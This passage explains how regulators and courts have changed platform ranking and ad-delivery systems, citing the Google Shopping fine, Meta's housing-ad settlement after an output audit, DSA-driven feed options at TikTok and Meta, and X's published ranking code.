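The clearest example in search is Google, which the Commission fined €2.42 billion under competition law in 2017 for placing its own shopping service at the top of the results and demoting its rivals. The evidence included records of about 1.7 billion searches. The EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. After the fine, Google let rival services bid for places in its shopping box, but rivals complained that the auction helped them little. The case shows that enforcement can change a ranking, though the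 change may not be enough.

In 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta and reached a settlement that required the company to change the system that chooses who sees housing advertisements. For *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019), Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues had bought advertisements on Facebook, aimed them all at the same broad audience and recorded who saw them. Facebook showed advertisements for timber jobs to an audience that was 90% male, and advertisements for supermarket jobs to one that was 85% female. American housing officials were already taking action against Facebook, so the audit can't fully explain the change.

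Under the settlement, Meta built a system that compares the people who have seen a housing advertisement with everyone eligible to see it, and adjusts delivery as the campaign runs. By the end of 2023, the two groups had to differ by no more than 10% in their balance of men and women for 91.7% of these advertisements, and in their estimated racial balance for 81%. An outside reviewer checked the figures. Nobody had to publish code. An output audit had shown what was wrong without identifying which part of the system caused it.

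The DSA has also changed feeds. When its main duties began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023, TikTok let EU users turn off personalisation and see locally popular videos. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to stop switching Dutch users back to its personalised feed after they had chosen another one. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom had brought the case, and Meta appealed. These changes gave users an alternative to the personalised feed but did not change how that feed scores content.

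X's repository contains one rule that X added because of a law, the filter for Brazil's 2026 elections. Outsiders could find it because X had published the code. If the Commission makes X change its ranking, researchers could look for that change in the code too, then compare feeds from before and after to see whether it made any difference.
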